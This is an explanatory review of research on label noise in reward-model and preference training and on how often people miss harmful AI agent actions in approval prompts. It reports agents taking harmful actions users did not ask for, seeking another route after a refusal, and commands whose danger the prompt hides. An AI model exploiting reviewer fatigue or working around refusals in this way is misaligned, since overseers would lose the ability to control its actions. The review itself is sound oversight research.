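In theory, random slips lower a reward model's confidence in its rankings long before they reverse many of those rankings. Researchers have tested this by deliberately swapping labels and training on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels usually does modest damage, and the damage becomes severe as the share approaches one half. None of the experiments below tested slip rates of 1 to 2%, where careful annotators' rates probably fall, but their results suggest that the damage there would be too small to notice.

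### Swapping up to half of the labels

Wu, whose participants failed to notice most swapped choices, also tested how such swaps affect a reward model. Wu trained two models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Before training, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the pairs. Wu trained the small model five times and the large one three times at each rate, then tested every trained model on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs.

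Wu measured each model's pairwise accuracy and average reward margin on all test pairs. The reward margin is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's.

The small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30% and 17.4 points with 50%. Accuracy was close to chance with half the labels swapped, so the model trained on unaltered labels must have ranked only about two thirds of the test pairs correctly.

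The reward margin shrank much faster. For the small model, it halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped, and for the large one, at 32.6%. Wu estimated these halfway points from an S-shaped curve fitted to the results, without training models at those exact rates. Wu had no measurements for the large model between 30% and 50%.

For small score differences, the flip model predicts a halfway point of 25%, so the small model lost its margin sooner than predicted and the large one later. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more wrong labels, but the two models also differed in design and learning rate. Greater tolerance in larger models would help developers, whose reward models typically have 7 billion parameters or more.

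HH-RLHF was already noisy before Wu swapped anything, with 10 to 15% of its labels wrong by Wu's own estimate. The existing errors and the swaps do not simply add up, because swapping a wrong label corrects it. If 12.5% of the labels were wrong at the start, swapping 10% at random gives

$$0.125 \times 0.9 + 0.875 \times 0.1 = 0.20$$

Under the same assumption, the margins halved when about 25% and 37% of all labels were wrong. The "0%" models had therefore been trained on far more wrong labels than slips alone would produce.

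### Why accuracy hides the damage

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which response the model scores higher, so it stays the same if the swaps reduce the better response's lead from 2 points to 1.

Changes in ranking can also cancel out in the accuracy score. With 10% of labels swapped, the small model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on unaltered labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so the model must have switched from right to wrong on about 6.1% of pairs and from wrong to right on about 5.2%. Two models trained on identical labels would also differ on some pairs, so the swaps did not cause all of these changes. But with 30% swapped, the share of changed rankings rose to 20.4%.

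Errors in the test labels make the measured drop even smaller. If 10 to 15% of those labels are wrong, a measured drop of 0.9 points corresponds to a true drop of 1.1 to 1.3 points.

The small model mostly became less certain, as the theory predicts. It ranked 39% of test pairs correctly and with high confidence when Wu swapped no labels, and almost none when Wu swapped half. Confident errors did not become more common.

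The swaps also raised the correlation between a response's length and its score, from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 with 30% swapped. The simple theory doesn't predict this rise, and Wu had chosen the pairs without regard to length. Wu attributes the rise to the model relying more on superficial features as the labels became less informative. Random errors may therefore strengthen a bias the model already has, at least at these high rates.

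More sensitive tests can reveal the damage. Comparing two models' results pair by pair detected it in 64% of comparisons when 10% of labels were swapped, and in all comparisons when 20% were swapped. But this test requires a model trained on clean labels, and a developer who had one would use that model instead.

Accuracy was also misleading in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, by Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025). They trained language models on labels that recorded which of two preferences was stronger. When they made those labels uninformative, models trained with one version of their method became slightly more accurate on test pairs but wrote worse answers.

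### Clear pairs and close pairs

Wu also chose which labels to swap according to the reward margin. For one set of models, Wu swapped the training labels on the 30% of pairs with the highest margins, where one response was clearly better. For another set, Wu swapped the labels on the 30% with the lowest margins, where the responses were close.

| Labels swapped | Test pairs the small model ranked differently |
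|---|---|
| 30% at random | 20% |
| The clearest 30% | 23% |
| The closest 30% | 40% |
| 50% at random | 44% |

Swapping the labels on close pairs nearly eliminated the reward margin in both models, while swapping them on clear pairs left it largely intact. This is surprising, because a wrong label on a clear pair should affect the scores much more. In the simulations in the previous section, a third of all labels were wrong, mostly on close pairs, and these errors did little harm.

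Part of the explanation may be that Wu reversed all of the closest pairs, whereas the simulated annotators chose the worse of two close responses less than half the time. People who can't tell two responses apart will guess and be right about half the time. They would have to know which response was better to get every close pair wrong. This could explain why Wu's swaps did more harm than ordinary errors on close pairs, but not why swapping the clear pairs did so little harm. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

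Random swaps are the better model for misclicks, which should be about as common on clear pairs as on close ones. Failures of attention are more likely to depend on the pair, and Xu and colleagues list distraction as one cause of flips.

### Picking the best of 64 responses

Wu then tested whether the reward models trained on altered labels chose worse responses. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses. Each reward model picked the response it scored highest from sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the reward model trained on unaltered labels scored the picks.

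With no labels swapped, the reward model's picks scored 0.335 higher with the judge than random picks did. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and it disappeared when half the labels were swapped.

The damaged model's score for its picks still rose as the number of responses grew. This happens with any set of scores, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of 8. Even if the scores were pure noise from a bell curve, the best of 64 would lie about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. A developer who watched only the reward model's score would think the selection was working.

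Wu's judge had learned from the same noisy dataset as the models it judged. The experiment therefore measures how far those models' choices drift from the undamaged model's, and people may not judge choices that drift further to be worse. Wu also points out that picking among finished responses is simpler than training a language model on the scores, and that such training gives the model more opportunity to exploit errors in the scores.

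### Starting from clean labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, avoided the problem of existing errors by using a large reward model in place of the annotator. They treated its scores as the truth, so the original labels were correct by definition. They then made between 5 and 50% of the labels wrong, in steps of 5 percentage points, and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a language model with 770 million parameters. One version summarised Reddit posts and another answered users in conversation.

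Gao and colleagues measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the large reward model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's answer. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above 50% with 45% of labels wrong, but it was below 50% when half were wrong.

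Gao and colleagues compared uniform flips with two kinds of error that mostly affect close pairs, and found that all three did similar harm at the same overall rate. This supports the idea that the close pairs in Wu's experiment did so much damage because Wu reversed all of them.

### Graded labels

Afsharrad and colleagues tested labels that record how strong a preference is, on a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced some of the labels in HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 8,700 comparisons, with random ones, then trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on it. A random label reverses a preference only three times in seven, so replacing 25% of labels reverses about 11% of preferences.

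At that rate, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but did not fall on a second test, RM-Bench. With half the labels replaced, accuracy on RewardBench was 75.7%.

In a second experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one grade up or down. Accuracy on RewardBench was 80.8% when they moved three quarters of the labels and 84.6% when they moved all of them. More errors should not make a model more accurate, so differences of about 4 points can probably arise by chance, and chance may also explain part of the drop to 80.4%.

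Moving every label by one grade did no visible harm. A one-grade error can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference. An annotator makes this kind of error by pressing the button next to the intended one on an ordered seven-point scale, whereas with only two buttons, every misclick reverses the label. A graded scale might therefore make many misclicks nearly harmless, although nobody has tested this with real misclicks.

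### Simulated robots

Wrong labels did much more harm in older experiments on teaching simulated robots. In *B-Pref*, two leading methods of 2021 often did poorly when the simulated annotator gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues later ran one of those methods, PEBBLE, alongside their own:

| Wrong labels | Walking task, score | Button-pressing task, success rate |
|---|---|---|
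| None | 877 | 100% |
| 10% | 749 | 93% |
| 30% (with twice as many labels as at 10%) | 431 | 22% |

These experiments used far fewer labels than HH-RLHF contains. The walking task with 10% errors used only 500. The robot also learns while the labels are coming in, so a wrong label can change how it moves and therefore which clips the annotator sees next. Developers who collect a large dataset before training avoid that effect.

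More labels made up for much of the loss. When 30% of labels were wrong, doubling the total number of labels from 10,000 to 20,000 raised the success rate of Cheng and colleagues' method on the button task from 39% to 80%.

They also had five students with no background in robotics judge a robot's attempts at backflips. The students' choices conflicted with an expert-designed score nearly 40% of the time, yet the robot learned to do several backflips in a row from 100 of their labels. That many conflicts cannot all be slips, and some may not have been errors. The students knew only that the robot was supposed to do backflips, while the score reflected the experts' more detailed idea of a good backflip.

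### Supervisors who are weak or in a hurry

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied supervisors who often judge wrongly. They used small language models to supervise larger ones on maths problems, database queries and safe responses to instructions. The larger models learned from the small models' flawed examples but still outperformed the small models.

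Adding DPO on the small models' flawed comparisons improved the larger models little further or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. On the maths problems, DPO helped when Ye and colleagues replaced the flawed comparisons with perfect ones. Flawed comparisons helped only with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, but that penalty also kept the model from correcting errors it had already learned. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger penalties generally did not reduce the harm from wrong labels.

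Ye and colleagues then recruited people online and asked them to spend 30 seconds to a minute on each comparison. In each of two rounds, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,000 of these comparisons. DPO improved the model slowly when the penalty was strong, and quickly when it was weak, though the improvement then stalled. They got better results by using the comparisons to replace poor examples in the training data and then retraining the model from scratch.

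The hurried people seem to have judged better than the small models. Ye and colleagues observe that the results looked most like their simulations with flawed examples and reliable comparisons, which suggests that these answers were fairly easy to compare even in a minute. The small models' errors tended to be systematic, such as failures of reasoning, so DPO's failure in the simulations is not evidence that a similar number of random slips would do as much harm.

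### Wrong answers in tasks that a program can check

Developers also train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's answer with a recorded one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The human error that matters here is a wrong recorded answer.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the supposedly wrong answers used to train a model in an earlier study and found that at least 16% of them were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one on record, and sometimes the checking program had failed to recognise a correct answer in a different format. The model trained on these answers had come within 5% of one trained on correct answers, and some researchers had concluded that this kind of reinforcement learning barely needed correct answers.

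Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the rest. It was 8 to 10% less accurate than a model trained on correct answers, and did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box, as the instructions required. When 10% of the recorded answers were wrong, accuracy was 1.5% lower. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, and Zhu and Kang found no rate at which errors were harmless. When half the answers were wrong, none of the five improved training methods they tried did consistently better than the basic one.

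Errors made by real people did similar damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries, and found that 372 of the translations (62%) were wrong. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5.7 to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on corrected ones.

These percentages can't be compared directly with those for preference labels. A preference label has only two possible values, so the labels carry no information when half of them are wrong. If half of the recorded answers to maths problems are wrong, the model still learns correct answers from the other half.

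A wrong recorded answer is also harder to outweigh with correct labels than a wrong preference label is. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, each problem had one recorded answer, and the model attempted the problem 16 times in each round. If the recorded answer was wrong, every attempt that matched it earned a reward. The wrong answers came from the same model before training, so it was already inclined to give them, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct answers.

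A typing slip would usually produce an answer that the model would seldom give. Random numbers resemble such slips more closely, and they did even more harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced all the recorded answers with random numbers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8% below its level before training. They did not test a few mistyped answers among thousands of correct ones, which is what slips would produce.

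### What this implies for slips

The lowest error rate in any of these experiments was 5%, in Gao and colleagues' study, and most started at 10% or higher. The figures in the last column of the table are inferred by assuming that losses are proportional to the share of wrong labels.

| What the researchers measured | Loss in the experiment | Inferred loss at 1 to 2% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy on HH-RLHF | 0.9 points at 10% | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
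| Reward margin on HH-RLHF | Half at 16% (small model) or 33% (large model) | 2 to 6% |
| Win rate after DPO | Less than 10 points for each 10% | Less than 1 to 2 points |
| Accuracy in maths, with wrong recorded answers | 1.5% at 10% | 0.15 to 0.3% |
| Walking score of a simulated robot | 15% at 10% | 1.5 to 3% |

The assumption probably overstates the loss of accuracy on HH-RLHF, where the loss grew faster than the share of swapped labels. It may understate the loss in maths, where the first 10% of wrong answers caused more than 10% of the total loss.

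Losses this small would be very hard to detect. With 8,552 test pairs, chance alone can move a reward model's measured accuracy by about 1 point in either direction, which is several times the inferred effect of slips. Slips would also account for few of the wrong labels in a dataset like HH-RLHF. If 12.5% of its labels are already wrong, adding random slips at a rate of 1% would raise the total to only 13.3%.

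The inferred losses apply only if the slips are spread evenly. A 1% slip rate in a dataset of 20,000 comparisons produces 200 wrong labels. If all 200 were among 500 comparisons on one subject, perhaps long medical answers that annotators found tedious to read, 40% of the labels on that subject would be wrong. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the win rate began to fall steeply at about that error rate. The reward model's accuracy on the whole dataset would hardly change.

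## How often people miss harmful AI actions they are asked to approve

A reviewer's errors do damage only when the action under review is harmful. The expected number of harmful actions that get through is

$$\text{harmful actions let through} = \text{actions reviewed} \times \text{share that are harmful} \times \text{miss rate}$$

Suppose reviewers handle a million actions and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, for a total of 100 harmful actions. Reviewers with a miss rate of 1% would let one through, and those with a miss rate of 86.4% would let through about 86. If the only errors were misclicks at a rate of 1 in 1,000, one harmful action would get through for every ten million actions reviewed.

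The share of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the real share will differ between agents and jobs. The 86.4% figure comes from an experiment with more than a thousand people.

### One dangerous command in each session

Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an automated check would replace most of these requests, and supported the change with a test of human reviewers.

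A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

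The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and approved the other 910. Allowing only for sampling error, the true catch rate is between about 12% and 16%. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline accounts for few of the misses. If testers had caught 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved 874.

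The rise may not be entirely due to fatigue either. Anthropic does not explain how the experimenters chose when to show the dangerous command. Unless they chose at random, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through prompts fastest.

### What the testers had to lose

The testers had nothing of their own at stake. A tester arguably made no error by reasoning that no command could hurt anyone in a practice environment and approving it to get on with the paid work. A developer whose agent can reach the company's customer records has more reason to read each command. On the other hand, people who know that someone is evaluating them might be expected to take extra care, and these commands were supposed to be obviously harmful.

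Higher stakes would need to have a very large effect to make this kind of review safe. If developers at work caught five times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still let through 32 of the 100 harmful actions in the example.

Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that about 14% of testers read every prompt, or that every tester read about 14% of prompts. Finding the careful testers would help a company in the first case but not in the second.

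Anthropic was also defending a product change, and a low score for human reviewers helped its case. Its article does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obviously harmful they were. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. He asks for more independent confirmation of the company's claims, mainly those about automated protection against instructions hidden in web pages and files.

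Anthropic looked at sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. So developers do approve harmful actions in their own work, but the miss rate can't be calculated from these figures because they don't include the harmful actions that users refused.

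### Approval rates in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that many of them approve by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign of this and may well be right. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refuses every harmful action and nothing else will approve 99.99% of prompts. Users refuse 3%, 300 times as many as that reviewer would, presumably because they often refuse commands for reasons other than danger.

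An approval rate mostly reflects what the agent proposes. Measuring a miss rate requires knowing which actions were harmful, and the experimenters knew because they had planted the harmful ones.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which shows that they don't approve whatever appears on the screen. But a plan contains more to object to than a command that lists the files in a folder, so the gap between 39% and 3% does not measure inattention.

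Some people who approve everything may still supervise the agent by watching it and stepping in when it goes wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. A developer who supervises this way may notice more than one who answers every prompt. But interrupting can't stop an action that finishes in a second, such as deleting a database.

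Frequent approval is also poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or the need to keep work moving. If a tool gives an agent wider permissions because its user keeps approving its actions, it may be doing so because the user is tired.

Many users have stopped reviewing some actions. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

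The miss rate in those sessions is 100%, since nobody is asked. If they contain a quarter of all harmful actions, and reviewers in the other sessions do as badly as the testers, the overall miss rate is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.864 = 0.898$$

This is hardly worse than 86.4%, so users who switch the prompts off lose little protection. If reviewers missed only 1% of harmful actions, switching the prompts off just as often would raise the overall miss rate to about 26%.

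In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. The sample is tiny and the answers are self-reported, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

### Dangers that the prompt does not show

Reading the prompt is sometimes not enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. In 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information. (A few reports must fall into both groups, since the two add up to 111.)

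Approval prompts usually show a command and leave the user to work out what it will do to their files. One report involved a request to run a program called setup.py. The name is ordinary, but approving the request allows any code in the file to run. A reviewer who reads that prompt carefully and approves it has made a mistake that closer reading of the prompt would not have prevented. The collection that includes this report contains only cases that ended in damage, so it can't show how often users are fooled.

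Some actions are harmful only in combination with earlier ones. A conventional approval prompt leaves the reviewer to remember what the agent has already done, so *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests approval screens that show the combined consequences. Checking the finished code later may not reveal the problem either, because the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces (*From Delegation to Action Approval*). For example, an agent can send a password to an outside server and still produce correct code.

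Refusing a harmful action does not always prevent the harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If the second route is just as harmful and a reviewer catches each one independently 13.6% of the time, the reviewer will stop both only 1.8% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because someone who has just refused a dangerous command will look harder at the next one.

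### Attention during a long watch

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people spend two hours watching a hand move round a blank dial in regular steps and reporting the rare times it jumped two steps at once. Detection accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that most later studies of the timing of this decline also found a steep early drop followed by a slower one.

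Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of 75 years of this research, that Mackworth reduced or removed the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Reminding reviewers to concentrate after they miss a harmful command is therefore unlikely to help much.

Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they watch for them. People may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, demand more evidence before they report one, or stop looking for a while. In one experiment from the 1960s, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. Over time, they tended to report fewer of the larger disks but also raised fewer false alarms, and their ability to tell the difference did not change.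 Klein and Feltmate point out that someone who looks away for part of the session would also make fewer correct reports and fewer false alarms.

A permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, unlike the double jump on Mackworth's dial, which was over in a moment. A reviewer whose attention wanders for ten seconds can still read the prompt afterwards. The decline in Anthropic's test therefore probably has as much to do with reviewers growing used to the prompts as with failing to keep watch.

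### Rare dangers

People, including professionals at work, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later examined the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers when they were common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news report on the study.

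People miss much rarer targets even more often. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed data from a phone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage for forbidden items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

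These figures mean that making an agent safer can make its reviewers less useful. Suppose that harmful commands fall from 1% of a million actions to 0.1%, and that reviewers do as well as the players did. At 1%, there are 10,000 harmful commands and reviewers miss 8% of them, or 800. At 0.1%, there are 1,000 and reviewers miss 73%, or 730. The agent issues a tenth as many harmful commands, but the number that get past review falls by only 70. The comparison is rough, because the game's rare items were hidden among many others that appeared more often, and players were always looking for something.

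Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss targets more often when they are rare. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to say that one was present, but on average they were no worse at telling targets from everything else. This drop in willingness was larger when people were told after every answer whether they had been right, so laboratory studies that give such feedback may overstate the drop at work. Smaller studies also reported larger drops, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished.

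A reviewer who becomes less willing to refuse may be acting quite sensibly. Imagine that every command gives the reviewer an impression of danger, which varies on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for harmless commands and 2 for harmful ones. The reviewer refuses anything above a threshold $t$. If $h$ is the share of commands that are harmful, and missing one costs $C$ times as much as refusing a harmless one, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

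$$t = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-h}{hC}$$

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a needless refusal, the results are:

| Share of commands that are harmful | Harmful commands missed | Harmless commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.4% | 58% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.05% |

The reviewer recognises danger equally well in every row. When 1 in 10,000 commands is harmful, refusing any but the most alarming commands wastes more of the reviewer's time than it saves.

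The consequences of each kind of error matter as much as the rarity of harmful commands. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the reviewer in the last row should miss only 16% of harmful commands, while refusing 16% of harmless ones. For Anthropic's testers, a miss had almost no consequences, and in that case the best policy in the model is to approve everything. It is therefore risky to apply the 86.4% figure to developers with a live database to protect.

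*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. In the study, 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when Ts were rare. The participants got no feedback, and neither do most people who approve commands. If Dewis and colleagues are right, many missed harmful commands are lapses in attention and not the result of a sensible threshold.

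People can miss harmful commands even if they have been told to expect them and see them often. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports that players of a browser game missed a third of the harmful commands when about 34% of all commands were harmful.

### Getting used to warnings

People respond less to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured it on people's own phones. They asked students to download three Android apps every weekday for three weeks from an app store the researchers had secretly built, and to try out and rank the apps. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested.

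The students had instructions to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. They had to pass a quiz on the four permissions before starting. They believed the apps might be dangerous and that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many bad ones.

The 102 students who took part for long enough saw about five warnings a day. At the start, they failed to reject 13% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, this miss rate had risen to 45% among students whose warnings always looked the same and 24% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Students regained some of the lost attention after a day or more without warnings.

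More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, and the students saw only five warnings a day, so neither rarity nor a heavy workload can explain this decline. The students knew the rule, had something to lose, and only needed to read a short list. Developers can see more approval prompts in an hour than these students saw warnings in a week.

Vance and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment that more closely resembles Anthropic's. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession, then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. The similarity to the 13.6% in Anthropic's test is a coincidence, but these researchers, unlike Anthropic, had no commercial interest in a coding agent.

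### Whether agents wear down the people who supervise them

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point where people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that tiredness is only part of the problem, and that the way companies design agents also erodes the abilities people need to supervise them.

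They argue that the person who approves an agent's actions is usually also trying to get work done with it. The user has to judge each step as an expert would, keep the agent's plan in mind and foresee side effects, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. In these conditions people fall back on quick rules, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

Users also get less practice over time. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does by itself, the less its operator practises the work and the less prepared they are when the machine fails. A developer who has let an agent write the database code for a year may no longer see at a glance what a dangerous command would do.

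They also warn of a feedback loop through training. Developers can use people's responses to an agent as training feedback. If a user approved a harmful action without reading it, that approval would then count in the action's favour. These errors would not cancel out as random misclicks do, because people are most likely to approve an action without reading it when it looks routine.

This is a position paper, and its evidence for the loss of skill comes mostly from other uses of AI and from older kinds of automation. Anthropic's test cannot settle the question because it lasted only one session, and skills fade over months. In the usage data, experienced users approve more automatically, consistent with the argument, but they also interrupt more often, which suggests that at least some of them are still paying attention.

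Early in the session, when testers had answered few prompts, they already approved 83% of dangerous commands, which suggests that rest breaks alone would not solve the problem. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other software, or they may have seen no reason to read them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies change the agent's design as well as the reviewer's schedule, so that people stop and think when it matters.

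### How little of this is slips

A practised person presses the wrong button about once in 1,000 attempts. The miss rates in these studies are all more than a hundred times as high:

| Reviewers | Miss rate | Multiple of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, when cancers were common | 12% | 120 |
| Radiologists, in the clinic | 30% | 300 |
| Students with unchanging app warnings, after three weeks | 45% | 450 |
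| Players of the luggage game, for the rarest items | 73% | 730 |
| Anthropic's testers | 86.4% | 864 |

Some of these tasks are hard. A radiologist paying full attention can still miss a faint tumour. But the forbidden app permissions were written in plain words, and Anthropic describes its commands as clearly dangerous.

Misclicks probably made almost no difference to Anthropic's result. If 1 in 1,000 of the testers who meant to refuse had pressed "approve" by accident, we would expect only 0.14 such accidents among the roughly 143 who noticed the danger.

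Pressing "approve" out of habit is a more plausible explanation for the testers' misses, but even the 17.7% error rate for rare stop signals in the go/no-go experiments is about a fifth of the testers' miss rate.

Attention and task design therefore limit this kind of review today, rather than the lowest achievable slip rate. Reviewers would have to reduce their other misses to about 1% of harmful actions before misclicks made up even a tenth of the total. The high stakes of real work don't change this conclusion unless they improve people's performance enormously. Developers who missed only 10% of the harmful commands aimed at their own systems would still miss a hundred times as many as they would through misclicks alone.

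## Second reviewers and majority votes

A second reviewer removes far fewer errors than multiplying two error rates would suggest, because people tend to miss the same things. In three sets of results from factories and hospitals, a second check removed only about 30% of the errors that would otherwise have remained. Majority votes on preference labels have the same weakness. A company training a reward model usually gains more by labelling new pairs than by relabelling old ones.

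### What independent checks would achieve

Suppose two reviewers each miss 1% of harmful actions, and an action runs only if both approve it. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given harmful action is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

For preference labels, a company can give the same pair to three annotators and keep the majority's choice. If each annotator flips the label with probability $e$, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when two or three of them flip it:

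$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = 3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

At a flip rate of 5%, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. With five annotators, that falls to about 0.1%.

Extra reviewers help much less when each of them misses most errors. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands they saw. Two such reviewers, if independent, would both approve 75% of them, and getting the joint miss rate below 1% would take 32 reviewers. A majority vote among three would do worse than a single reviewer, because two would have to refuse the same command. That would happen only 5% of the time, while a single reviewer catches 13.6%. Letting any one of the three block the command would raise the catch rate to 36%.

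That rule leads to more needless refusals. If two reviewers each refuse 5% of harmless actions, and either can block an action, together they will block almost 10%.

### Five levels of dependence

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), the draft handbook for THERP, discusses one person checking another's work. Swain and Guttmann call full independence between the two people "most unusual". They also think a checker is unlikely to repeat all of the other person's errors, so most cases fall between these extremes.

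THERP divides that range into five levels. Each level has a formula that takes $p$, the probability that the checker would err when working alone, and gives the probability that the checker errs after the other person has erred. *P-203* (Boring and Gertman, 2016), a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists these formulas, which reproduce the values in the 1980 draft. The last two columns assume that each person has a 1% probability of error when working alone.

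| Dependence | Probability of the second error | At p = 1% | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $p$ | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | $(1+19p)/20$ | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | $(1+6p)/7$ | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | $(1+p)/2$ | 50.5% | 1 in 198 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

The three middle formulas all have the form $p + k(1-p)$, where $k$ is 1/20, 1/7 or 1/2. One reading is that whatever misled the first person also misleads the second with probability $k$, and otherwise the second has their usual chance of error. When $p$ is small, the result depends much more on $k$ than on $p$. Under high dependence, replacing a second reviewer who errs 1% of the time with one who errs 0.1% of the time would lower the chance of a second error only from 50.5% to 50.05%.

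The values of $k$ are expert judgements. Swain and Guttmann chose the formulas so that a second error would follow the first about 5, 15 or 50% of the time, which they thought realistic. They had tried 25, 50 and 75%, but found the step from zero to low dependence too large, because it raised the chance of a joint failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400. They called the new values interim. According to Boring and Gertman, THERP's approach is still the basis for most work on dependence.

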